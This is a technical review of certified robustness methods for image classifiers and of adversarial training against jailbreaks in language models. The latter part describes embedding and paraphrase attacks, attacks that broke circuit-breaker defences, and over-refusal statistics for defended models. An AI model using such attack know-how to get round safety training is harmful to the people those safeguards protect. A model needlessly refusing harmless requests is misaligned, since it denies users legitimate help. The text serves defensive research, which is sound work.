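$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

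In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves 61 percent of the votes, still a majority, and a change of length 0.64 leaves exactly half. Since the base classifier might be this worst case, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. The theorem makes no assumption about the network's size or architecture.

For a neural network, the exact vote shares are out of reach, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them.

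1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If the candidate gets exactly 90 percent of the votes, the bound is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. Because the bound is estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with high probability. At this confidence level, the expected number of false certificates in 10,000 images is at most ten. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ, because even a unanimous vote only proves that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993.

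The certificate is valid for any base classifier, but an ordinary network classifies noisy images poorly, so its certified radii would rarely be large. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier with cross-entropy on images with the same Gaussian noise used for certification. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. With the same small residual network for both methods, smoothing certified more CIFAR-10 images at all but the smallest radii than training on a convex relaxation, the strongest earlier L2 method they tested.

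### Training for the certificate

Noisy cross-entropy treats each noisy copy separately, whereas the certificate depends on the vote. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proposed SmoothAdv, which runs adversarial training against the smoothed classifier. Its attacker averages the probability of the correct class over m noisy copies before taking the logarithm:

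$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ -\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_y(x+\delta+\eta_i)\right)$$

where each $\eta_i$ is a sample of noise. The trainer then minimises ordinary cross-entropy on noisy copies of the attacked image.

The attack depends on whether the attacker averages over noisy copies before or after taking the cross-entropy. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies, and one change to the input gives the correct class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.001 on the copies, while another gives 0.3 on both. An attacker who averages the two cross-entropies prefers the first change, because its average is 3.57 rather than 1.20, even though it leaves one correct vote and the second change leaves none. The SmoothAdv attacker averages the probabilities first, which gives 0.40 and 0.30, and so picks the second change. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the cross-entropies and found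 the attack ineffective. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier also gives noticeably smaller certificates than SmoothAdv.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, dropped the attack and trained on the radius formula itself. Counted votes have no useful gradient, so MACER replaces vote shares with average probabilities. Let $\hat p_y$ be the average for the correct class and $\hat p_j$ the average for the runner-up. The loss is

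$$-\log\hat p_y+\frac{\lambda\sigma}{2}\max\left(\gamma-\left[\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_y)-\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_j)\right],\,0\right)$$

and the second term applies only to correctly classified images. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ grows without limit near 1, so MACER stops rewarding a larger radius once the bracket reaches γ. With the published γ of 8, this happens at a radius of 4σ, close to the most that 100,000 samples can certify. For averages of 0.9 and 0.1, with σ = 0.5 and the published λ of 4, the cross-entropy term is 0.11 and the radius term is 5.4. The radius term therefore dominates the loss on an image that the classifier already gets right.

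The table gives Zhai and colleagues' results for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at several L2 radii. All the networks are 110-layer ResNets. The column for radius 0 is clean accuracy.

| σ | Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noisy cross-entropy | 75 | 60 | 43 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 74 | 67 | 57 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 81 | 71 | 59 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
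| 0.5 | Noisy cross-entropy | 65 | 54 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 9 |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 50 | 46 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 29 |
| 0.5 | MACER | 66 | 60 | 53 | 46 | 38 | 19 |
| 1.0 | Noisy cross-entropy | 47 | 39 | 34 | 28 | 21 | 14 |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 45 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 25 |
| 1.0 | MACER | 45 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 25 |

At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, SmoothAdv improves certified accuracy by 14 points over noisy cross-entropy, and MACER improves it by 16. MACER also raises clean accuracy at the two lower noise levels, which robust objectives rarely do. At σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv is better at the largest radii, but its clean accuracy is 50 percent. This is partly because Zhai and colleagues picked, from hundreds of published SmoothAdv networks, the one with the largest average radius at each noise level. Other settings keep more accuracy on clean images.

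These gains take much more computation. At σ = 0.25, training on one P100 graphics processor took 1.3 hours for noisy cross-entropy, 62 for MACER and 83 for SmoothAdv. MACER averages over 16 noisy copies per image, and its epochs took 16 times as long as those of plain training. It also ran for 440 epochs, while the others ran for 150. Zhai and colleagues report that MACER performs comparably to SmoothAdv after 150 epochs, in a quarter of the time, so the longer training doesn't explain MACER's lead over noisy cross-entropy. On ImageNet, training on four processors took 54 hours for noisy cross-entropy, 118 for MACER and 193 for SmoothAdv. The relative gap is smaller because MACER used only two noisy copies there and SmoothAdv used only one or two attack steps.

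Salman and colleagues also tried pre-training on extra data from ImageNet. This raised their best CIFAR-10 result from 58 to 62 percent at a radius of 0.5, but by only one percentage point at 1.5.

### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, and it can do so by removing the noise first. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a custom-trained denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier and applied randomised smoothing to the pair. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including this pair.

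Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a published diffusion model and trained nothing. Diffusion models already handle many levels of Gaussian noise, so the method only has to find the level that matches σ, rescale the noisy image and run a single denoising step. The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with the best noise level for each radius. "Best earlier" is the highest figure at that radius among the pre-2022 smoothing methods in their comparison.

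| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy cross-entropy | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| SmoothAdv | 56 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 20 |
| MACER | 57 | 43 | 31 | 25 | 14 |
| Best earlier | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoiser and ordinary classifier | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The denoiser is 14 points ahead at a radius of 0.5 and 10 points behind at 3. Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 2, but by their own figures an earlier method was slightly better at 1.5 and 2. They suspect that the denoiser fails at high noise because it hallucinates details from another class.

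Model size and data account for some of the lead. The ImageNet pair has more than 850 million weights, and its classifier was trained on additional images, while the networks trained with SmoothAdv and MACER had 50 layers. Carlini and colleagues separated these effects better on CIFAR-10, using a diffusion model and a 28-layer Wide ResNet that were both trained on that dataset alone. Before fine-tuning, the pair certified 55.7 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5, less than MACER. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised the figure to 63.8 percent, above the 60.4 percent of the best earlier method without extra data. At a radius of 1, the fine-tuned pair was still 3.4 points behind. Ordinary cross-entropy on denoised images can thus replace an objective built around the certificate, but only at small radii.

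Diffusion models are trained on the full range of noise, which turned out to be an advantage. When Carlini and colleagues trained a denoiser only on noise of σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier correctly identified 60.1 percent of the denoised images. With a standard diffusion model as the denoiser, it identified 72.3 percent at the same σ.

Later work mostly tries to fix the mismatch between denoised images and the images a classifier was trained on. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to detect hallucinated images and excludes them from fine-tuning. It reports the highest certified accuracy among denoised smoothing methods at every radius on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) guides the denoising over several steps and finds that extra random steps increase variance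 and systematically lower clean accuracy on ImageNet.

A specialised loss can still do better on simple images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that on MNIST, a pretrained classifier behind a diffusion denoiser certified 90.2 percent of digits at a radius of 0.75 with σ = 0.25. SmoothMix, which changes how the base classifier trains, certified 96.9 percent.

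### L2 certificates and L-infinity attacks

These percentages cannot be compared directly with the L-infinity results of interval-bound training. An L2 radius of 0.5 allows large changes to a few pixels, which an L-infinity limit of 8/255 rules out. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, well outside the 0.5 radius.

For the conversion to be valid, the L2 ball must contain every allowed L-infinity change. For a limit of 2/255, this requires a radius of 0.435. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2 percent of test images at that radius, slightly more than the 65 percent certified by the best deterministic methods at 2/255. They chose this network from all the networks in their study, including some trained on extra images. For a limit of 8/255, their best networks certify only about 25 percent at the required radius, while deterministic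 methods certify about 35 percent.

### Networks that cannot amplify a change

The vote gives a certificate because averaging over noise limits how fast the result can change. If $p(x)$ is the vote share of a class, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ changes by at most 1/σ times the length of the change to the input. A network can have such a limit without any noise. It is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does:

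$$\|f(x)-f(z)\|_2\le\|x-z\|_2$$

With two classes and a single score, the certified radius is the size of the score, because a smaller change to the input cannot bring the score to zero. With several classes, an input change of length ε can alter the gap between two scores by up to √2 ε, by lowering one and raising the other. A margin of 0.8 therefore certifies a radius of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The certificate is deterministic, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that it takes only the forward pass that computes the scores.

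Designers guarantee the limit layer by layer, since the whole network's limit is at most the product of its layers' limits. For ordinary networks this product is usually far too large for useful certification. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid the problem because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The activation function must not stretch distances either, and the absolute value, for example, does not.

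Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that the 1-Lipschitz constraint doesn't restrict the decisions a classifier can make, though many researchers assumed it makes networks less accurate. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by a large enough constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions, but its margins may become too small to certify much. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels.

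They blame the low accuracy of earlier networks on an overlooked setting in the loss. For two classes, cross-entropy with a temperature τ is

$$\log\left(1+\exp(-\tau\,y f(x))\right)$$

The temperature τ hardly matters for an ordinary network, which can scale up its own scores, but it matters for a 1-Lipschitz network, which cannot. Suppose one training image has a score of 0.5 on the correct side and another has 0.5 on the wrong side. With the usual τ of 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is only 1.6 times as large for the misclassified image as for the correct one. With τ = 10, it is 148 times as large. Training at a low temperature therefore widens the margins of images that are already classified correctly, while training at a high temperature focuses on correcting mistakes.

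The loss still determines how large the architecture's certificates are. Béthune and colleagues show that as τ approaches zero, the best network is the one with the largest average certificate, counting certificates on misclassified inputs as negative. Its error can be arbitrarily close to that of random guessing, even when the two classes do not overlap. As τ grows, the solution approaches the highest training accuracy and may overfit. The hinge loss, max(0, m − y f(x)), gives the same kind of control through its margin m. In experiments on CIFAR-10, changing these settings moved the networks along a Pareto front between clean and robust accuracy, and a small network reached 88.2 percent clean accuracy.

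### Certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to two billion weights. Their optimiser keeps every weight matrix orthogonal during the update, using at most five extra matrix multiplications. The spatial part of the network only shifts features between neighbouring positions, so it can't amplify anything. They trained with an existing loss, EMMA, and on ImageNet set its largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. The table gives percentages of test images at L2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

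| Data | Network | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL, 2022 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 2025 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 64 million weights | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | LipNeXt, 512 million weights | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
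| CIFAR-100 and generated images | LipNeXt, 512 million weights | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

Generated images helped, as they did in adversarial training, and raised BRONet's score by 12 points at the largest radius. With those images, seven earlier Lipschitz layer designs all scored between 52.2 and 54.5 percent at that radius, so the data mattered much more than the choice of layer.

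Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt network gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. This seems to conflict with Béthune and colleagues' claim that 1-Lipschitz networks can be any size without a risk of overfitting, as long as the margin is right. Their bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, so for photographs it is far too loose to be informative with 50,000 training images.

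On ImageNet, the two-billion-weight network has 57.0 percent clean accuracy and 41.2 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.14. A second one, trained for radius 1, has 41.0 percent clean accuracy and 22.4 percent certified accuracy at that radius. Smoothing does much better at radius 1 under the same L2 threat model, where a 50-layer network trained with plain noisy cross-entropy certifies 37 percent and the diffusion denoiser certifies 54 percent. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the smaller LipNeXt network is about level with noisy cross-entropy at σ = 0.25. LipNeXt certifies 59 percent at radius 0.28, while noisy cross-entropy certifies 60 percent at radius 0.25, and LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 6 points higher.

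### The cost of each prediction

A 1-Lipschitz network produces both a prediction and a certificate in one forward pass. An IBP-trained network also predicts in one pass, but certifying a new input can take a verifier much longer. Smoothing needs many passes even to predict without certifying, because a prediction from a single pass through the base classifier has no guarantee.

In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, a vote over 100 noisy copies of an image took 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images because the vote was too close to name a winner with 99.9 percent confidence. It abstained on 4 percent with 1,000 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. Computing a certificate from 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on ImageNet and 15 seconds on CIFAR-10. An attacker can exploit the abstentions with a change just inside the certified radius, which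 cannot reverse the true majority but can make the vote so close that the classifier frequently abstains.

A denoiser makes every pass slower. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 processor, so a certificate from 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. For ImageNet they report 1.5 seconds per image. At that rate, a vote over 100 copies would take two and a half minutes, and a certificate from 10,000 copies would take about four hours.

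Cross-entropy is therefore enough when the allowed L2 changes are small, good pretrained models exist for the data, and the application can tolerate the delay from voting. SmoothAdv and its successors still certify more images at large radii, using base classifiers small enough to vote quickly. If every answer must come from a single pass, a 1-Lipschitz network can provide the certificate, but its developer has to choose the temperature or margin to suit the target radius.

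## Adversarial training objectives for language models

Adversarial training for language models aims to prevent harmful answers rather than preserve a correct label. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has disguised them. The objectives range from cross-entropy on a refusal to losses on the model's internal representations. When researchers compared the two best-documented losses, each did better on some models. Changing the attacks and prompts used in training has made a more consistent difference. None of these methods produces a robustness certificate.

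### Harmful answers in place of wrong labels

An attacker who changes a photograph has to keep it recognisable, but one who writes a prompt doesn't have to preserve its meaning. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) therefore treats the prompt as a trigger for a harmful answer and lets the attacker reword a request, translate it or add text to it.

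The threat model is too loose for anyone to list the allowed changes, so researchers run several attacks on 40 to 100 harmful requests and report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The strictest version counts a request if any of the attacks works on it.

Like robust accuracy, this figure depends on the choice of attacks. It also depends on the judge, which is usually another language model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked their judge by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the successes it counted might be false positives.

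### Attacks on word vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each one into a vector called an embedding. An attacker who works with text can only swap or add whole tokens, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. R2D2, a 2024 method by Mazeika and colleagues, searches these combinations for attacks during training and needs 2,570 passes through the model per attacked example.

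Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the embeddings instead. For a harmful request x and a harmful answer h, their attacker looks for

$$\delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every token }i}\ \log p_\theta(h\,|\,x+\delta)$$

where $p_\theta(h\,|\,x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model writes h after reading the altered vectors. Ten steps of PGD take only 20 passes. The altered vectors usually match no real words, so the attack is a substitute for the text attacks that matter. Across a few models, the loss under the embedding attack had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under a text attack, although the reported significance level implies only about four models.

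Xhonneux and colleagues count at least 299 times fewer passes for their training than for R2D2. The difference in price is smaller, with *MixAT* (2025) estimating that training a model with 7 billion weights costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with embedding attacks. Part of the discrepancy is probably because nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take less compute than backward ones. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also attributes recent work on embeddings to the large amount of compute needed to search over text.

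### The refusal loss

CAT (continuous adversarial training), the first of two methods by Xhonneux and colleagues, uses a loss that Mazeika and colleagues had proposed for R2D2. Let s be a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't do that". The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(s\,|\,x+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(h\,|\,x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\log p_\theta(y'\,|\,x')$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the refusal, and the second penalises the harmful answer. The last term is cross-entropy on ordinary conversations (x′, y′). Mazeika and colleagues found that without this term a model may refuse every prompt.

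Suppose the refusal has probability 0.2 under attack and the harmful answer 0.6. The first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.51 = 1.10. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the sum falls to −4.5. Lowering the harmful answer's probability further, to 0.0001, brings the sum down to −9.1, even though the model was already refusing. The penalty has no lower limit and tends to dominate training. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained too far in this direction stopped answering harmless requests, so they almost switch off each term once it passes a threshold. They also use seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

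The attacker here raises only the probability of the harmful answer, which is one of the two attacked terms in the training objective. Even a perfect attacker might therefore miss the change that most reduces the probability of refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues considered a second attack for the refusal term but left it to future work because of the extra computation.

### The preference loss

Their second method, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), ranks the refusal above the harmful answer. With $p_0$ for the original model, it minimises the average of

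$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(s\,|\,x+\delta^*)}{p_0(s\,|\,x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(h\,|\,x+\delta^*)}{p_0(h\,|\,x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The published formula has an extra minus sign, which belongs to a different preference loss. Suppose that without an attack, the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.6 and the harmful answer 0.2, a ratio of 3. With β = 0.25, the loss is zero when the ratio under attack is 3e² ≈ 22. Above that ratio the loss rises again, so training doesn't push the harmful answer's probability down indefinitely. A smaller β raises the target ratio. In tests on Gemma, a small model from Google, a smaller β made the model more robust but less useful.

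Xhonneux and colleagues use no ordinary conversations in CAPO because they expect the comparison with the original model to preserve its normal behaviour. But the loss includes only harmful requests, and it controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer. The loss is also zero if the refusal has probability 0.0022 and the harmful answer 0.0001, even though the model then almost always writes something else.

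### Losses on internal representations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden layers. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers before the attack, $g_\theta$ the layers after it, and ℓ the loss for producing a given answer. Sheshadri and colleagues use

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),s\big),\qquad\delta^*\in\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),h\big)$$

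In practice, the researchers attack four layers and the embeddings at once, and train on both terms of the refusal loss. LAT therefore changes where the attack takes place but not what the trainer minimises. They hypothesise that hidden layers represent more abstract features, so training there should remove the source of unwanted behaviour more thoroughly. They consider this hypothesis supported but unconfirmed.

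Representation rerouting, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), puts the loss itself on the hidden layers and runs no attack in training. If $r_\theta$ is the trained model's hidden vector and $r_0$ the original model's, the loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

$$\max\big(\cos(r_\theta(x_h),r_0(x_h)),\,0\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|r_\theta(x_b)-r_0(x_b)\|_2$$

The first term turns the vector for harmful text $x_h$ until it is at right angles to its original direction. The second keeps the vector for harmless text $x_b$ where it was.

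The 2024 circuit breakers paper reported strong resistance to unseen attacks, including attacks on embeddings, with almost no loss of capability. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) then broke the models on every request with an improved embedding attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an embedding attack without a size limit also breaks models adversarially trained with CAT or CAPO, so this result doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than adversarial training.

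### Refusal loss against preference loss

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) used CAT and CAPO to train three more models. The table combines their results with those of Xhonneux and colleagues. Attack success is averaged over three attacks in the first two rows and four in the others. The last two columns give the share of 40 simple, harmless requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

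| Model | Success, undefended | Success, CAT | Success, CAPO | Answered, CAT | Answered, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25.8 | 15.8 | 0 | 65 | 90 |
| Gemma, 2B | 36.7 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 85.6 | 7.5 | 22.6 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Mistral, 7B | 85.0 | 10.0 | 44.1 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2, 7B | 11.3 | 10.6 | 0 | 97.5 | 85 |

CAPO did better on the two models that were originally hardest to attack, and CAT did better on the other three. One possible reason is that CAPO's formula targets a fixed improvement over the original model. If that model is 20 times as likely to write the harmful answer as the refusal, dividing this ratio by e² still leaves the harmful answer 2.7 times as likely. Neither paper tests this explanation. The zero for Phi-3-mini also does not hold for every attack in the same paper, one of which succeeded on 17.5 percent of requests.

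These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the loss because, on Phi-3-mini and Gemma, CAT used a larger attack size than CAPO, trained for 5 epochs instead of 20, and included ordinary conversations. By the paper's counts, a CAT run contained about 6,000 attacked examples and a CAPO run about 23,000. The test set also had only 40 requests, so each one changes a success rate by 2.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the objective with their own method, WARDEN. It keeps the attack, the data and the training budget of CAT or CAPO and changes only how the losses ℓ of the individual examples combine:

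$$\min_\theta\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}\exp\left(\frac{\ell}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)$$

This is the highest average loss over reweightings of the training examples, where ρ limits the reweighting and κ is a small penalty on it. If two examples have losses of 0 and 2, the second gets 88 percent of the weight when λ + κ = 1 and 55 percent when λ + κ = 10.

On Mistral, WARDEN lowered average attack success from 44.1 to 20.6 percent for CAPO and from 10.0 to 5.8 percent for CAT. The share of harmless requests answered fell by 2.5 and 5 points, respectively. On Zephyr, CAPO's attack success fell from 22.6 to 12.1 percent, but the model answered only 47.5 percent of harmless requests, down from 97.5. The objective can therefore affect robustness, but some of the apparent gain comes from refusing more often. WARDEN also has extra settings that Zhang and colleagues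 tuned for each model.

*Objective Matters* (2026) found that the choice of loss also affects robustness in ordinary fine-tuning, where training includes no attacks. For a Llama model trained on mathematics problems, attack success was similar for every loss after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens but differed sharply after longer training. Short runs may therefore hide differences between losses.

### Changing the attack or the prompts

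Refusal training provides some robustness even without attacks during training. On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues lowered the success rate of a text-suffix search from 19.7 to 3.9 percent with the refusal loss alone. Adding embedding and hidden-layer attacks to training lowered it to 0.9 percent but took nine times the compute. On Gemma, however, training with the preference loss and no attacks lowered suffix success by only 2.5 points. Training with ten-step attacks lowered it by 52.5 points and with a single-step attack by 62.5, though the single-step version lost slightly more general knowledge.

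MixAT keeps CAT's loss but changes the attack. In half of the training batches, it paraphrases the harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. On Zephyr, at least one of seven attacks succeeded on 67.5 percent of requests with CAT and 15 percent with MixAT. Training on paraphrases without embedding attacks gave 77.5 percent. Generating every attack in advance on the original model raised the rate on Llama-3 from 25 to 52.5 percent.

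Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, less than with CAT, but only because MixAT ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Each MixAT step took about one and a half times as long as a CAT step. Adding text-suffix attacks to a tenth of the training mix raised robustness further but increased the cost to $80.

Hu and colleagues changed the training prompts by generating them with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text. They gave the model a harmful answer and had it write prompts likely to lead to that answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 candidates and kept the 16 most effective, then trained on them with embedding attacks. They call this distributional adversarial training (DAT). DAT and their CAT baseline use the same loss, number of updates and tuned settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of the prompts well.

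The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B from both papers, in percent. "Broken" means at least one attack succeeded. "Answered" is the score on XSTest, a test for needless refusals. The undefended model's scores differ widely between the papers, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Training | Broken, *MixAT* | Answered, *MixAT* | Broken, Hu and colleagues | Answered, Hu and colleagues |
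|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 82.5 | 48.4 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 40.0 | 63.6 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Representation rerouting | Not tested | Not tested | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with suffix attacks | 15.0 | 47.6 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT | Not tested | Not tested | 36 | 46.4 |

Adding attacks to the evaluation erased most of the earlier gains. The attack success rate against MixAT rose from 15 to 77 percent, and LAT's advantage over CAT disappeared. The LAT result in *MixAT* was already in doubt, because retraining with the published code gave 67.5 percent instead of 40. Representation rerouting's high XSTest score can't be compared fairly with the other methods' scores, because its training data included XSTest.

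DAT's lead is less general than it appears, because the attack that broke the other models uses the same diffusion method that generated DAT's training prompts. That attack succeeded on 88 percent of requests against CAT and 32 percent against DAT, while none of the other four attacks exceeded 13 percent against either model. The test requests differed from the training ones, so DAT learned something that transfers to new requests, but testing its breadth fairly would require a strong attack unrelated to its training data.

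The quality of the prompts mattered as well as their source. At equal compliance with harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78 percent of the diffusion attacks, while training on the 16 least effective stopped 39 percent. Random variations of a request broke the model 88 percent of the time when it was trained on good prompts without embedding attacks.

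All the models in these studies are open and have at most 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest current systems.

### Needless refusals

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of helpfulness. Knowledge tests measure helpfulness poorly. CAT lowered Phi-3-mini's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 2 points, but it cut the share of simple harmless requests the model answered from 97.5 to 65 percent. Researchers usually run MMLU without chat formatting, and a model may refuse much more often with it. With chat formatting, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and a CAT model built on Zephyr refused 217.

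Xhonneux and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the data. The harmful requests in common training sets are mostly short commands, and the R2D2 model learned to refuse that style. It refused a story request phrased as a command but answered some politely phrased harmful requests.

Measured helpfulness also depends on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3 model complied with 99.8 percent of harmless requests by their own measure, but the released LAT model answered only 63.6 percent of XSTest in *MixAT*. MixAT's effect on XSTest results also varies by model. Zephyr answered 74 percent when trained with MixAT and 50 percent with CAT. Qwen2.5-14B answered 40 percent with MixAT and 52 percent with CAT, so part of MixAT's robustness on that model may come from refusing more often.

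### What the theorems cover

Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the average worst-case loss on real prompts and on generated ones:

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{real}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\tau$$

Here M is a limit on the size of the loss, and τ measures how far the generated prompts differ in distribution from real prompts that lead to the same harmful answers. With τ = 0.1, the gap could still be a fifth of M. Nobody can measure τ for natural language, and the training loss contains logarithms of probabilities, which have no fixed limit. Even if both conditions held, the bound would apply to the average over prompts, but an attacker can choose the worst one.

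*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why perturbing embeddings during training helps defend against attacks on the input. Its theorems cover a simplified linear model that learns a task from examples in its prompt, where an attacker can alter the last few. They help explain the method but give no guarantee for a real language model.

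A certificate for embedding attacks would also not cover most text attacks. It could cover every small change to the vectors of the existing tokens, but not the new tokens an attacker creates by adding a sentence. DAT doesn't define a set of small changes to certify, because Hu and colleagues limit only the number of attack steps, not the size of the perturbation.
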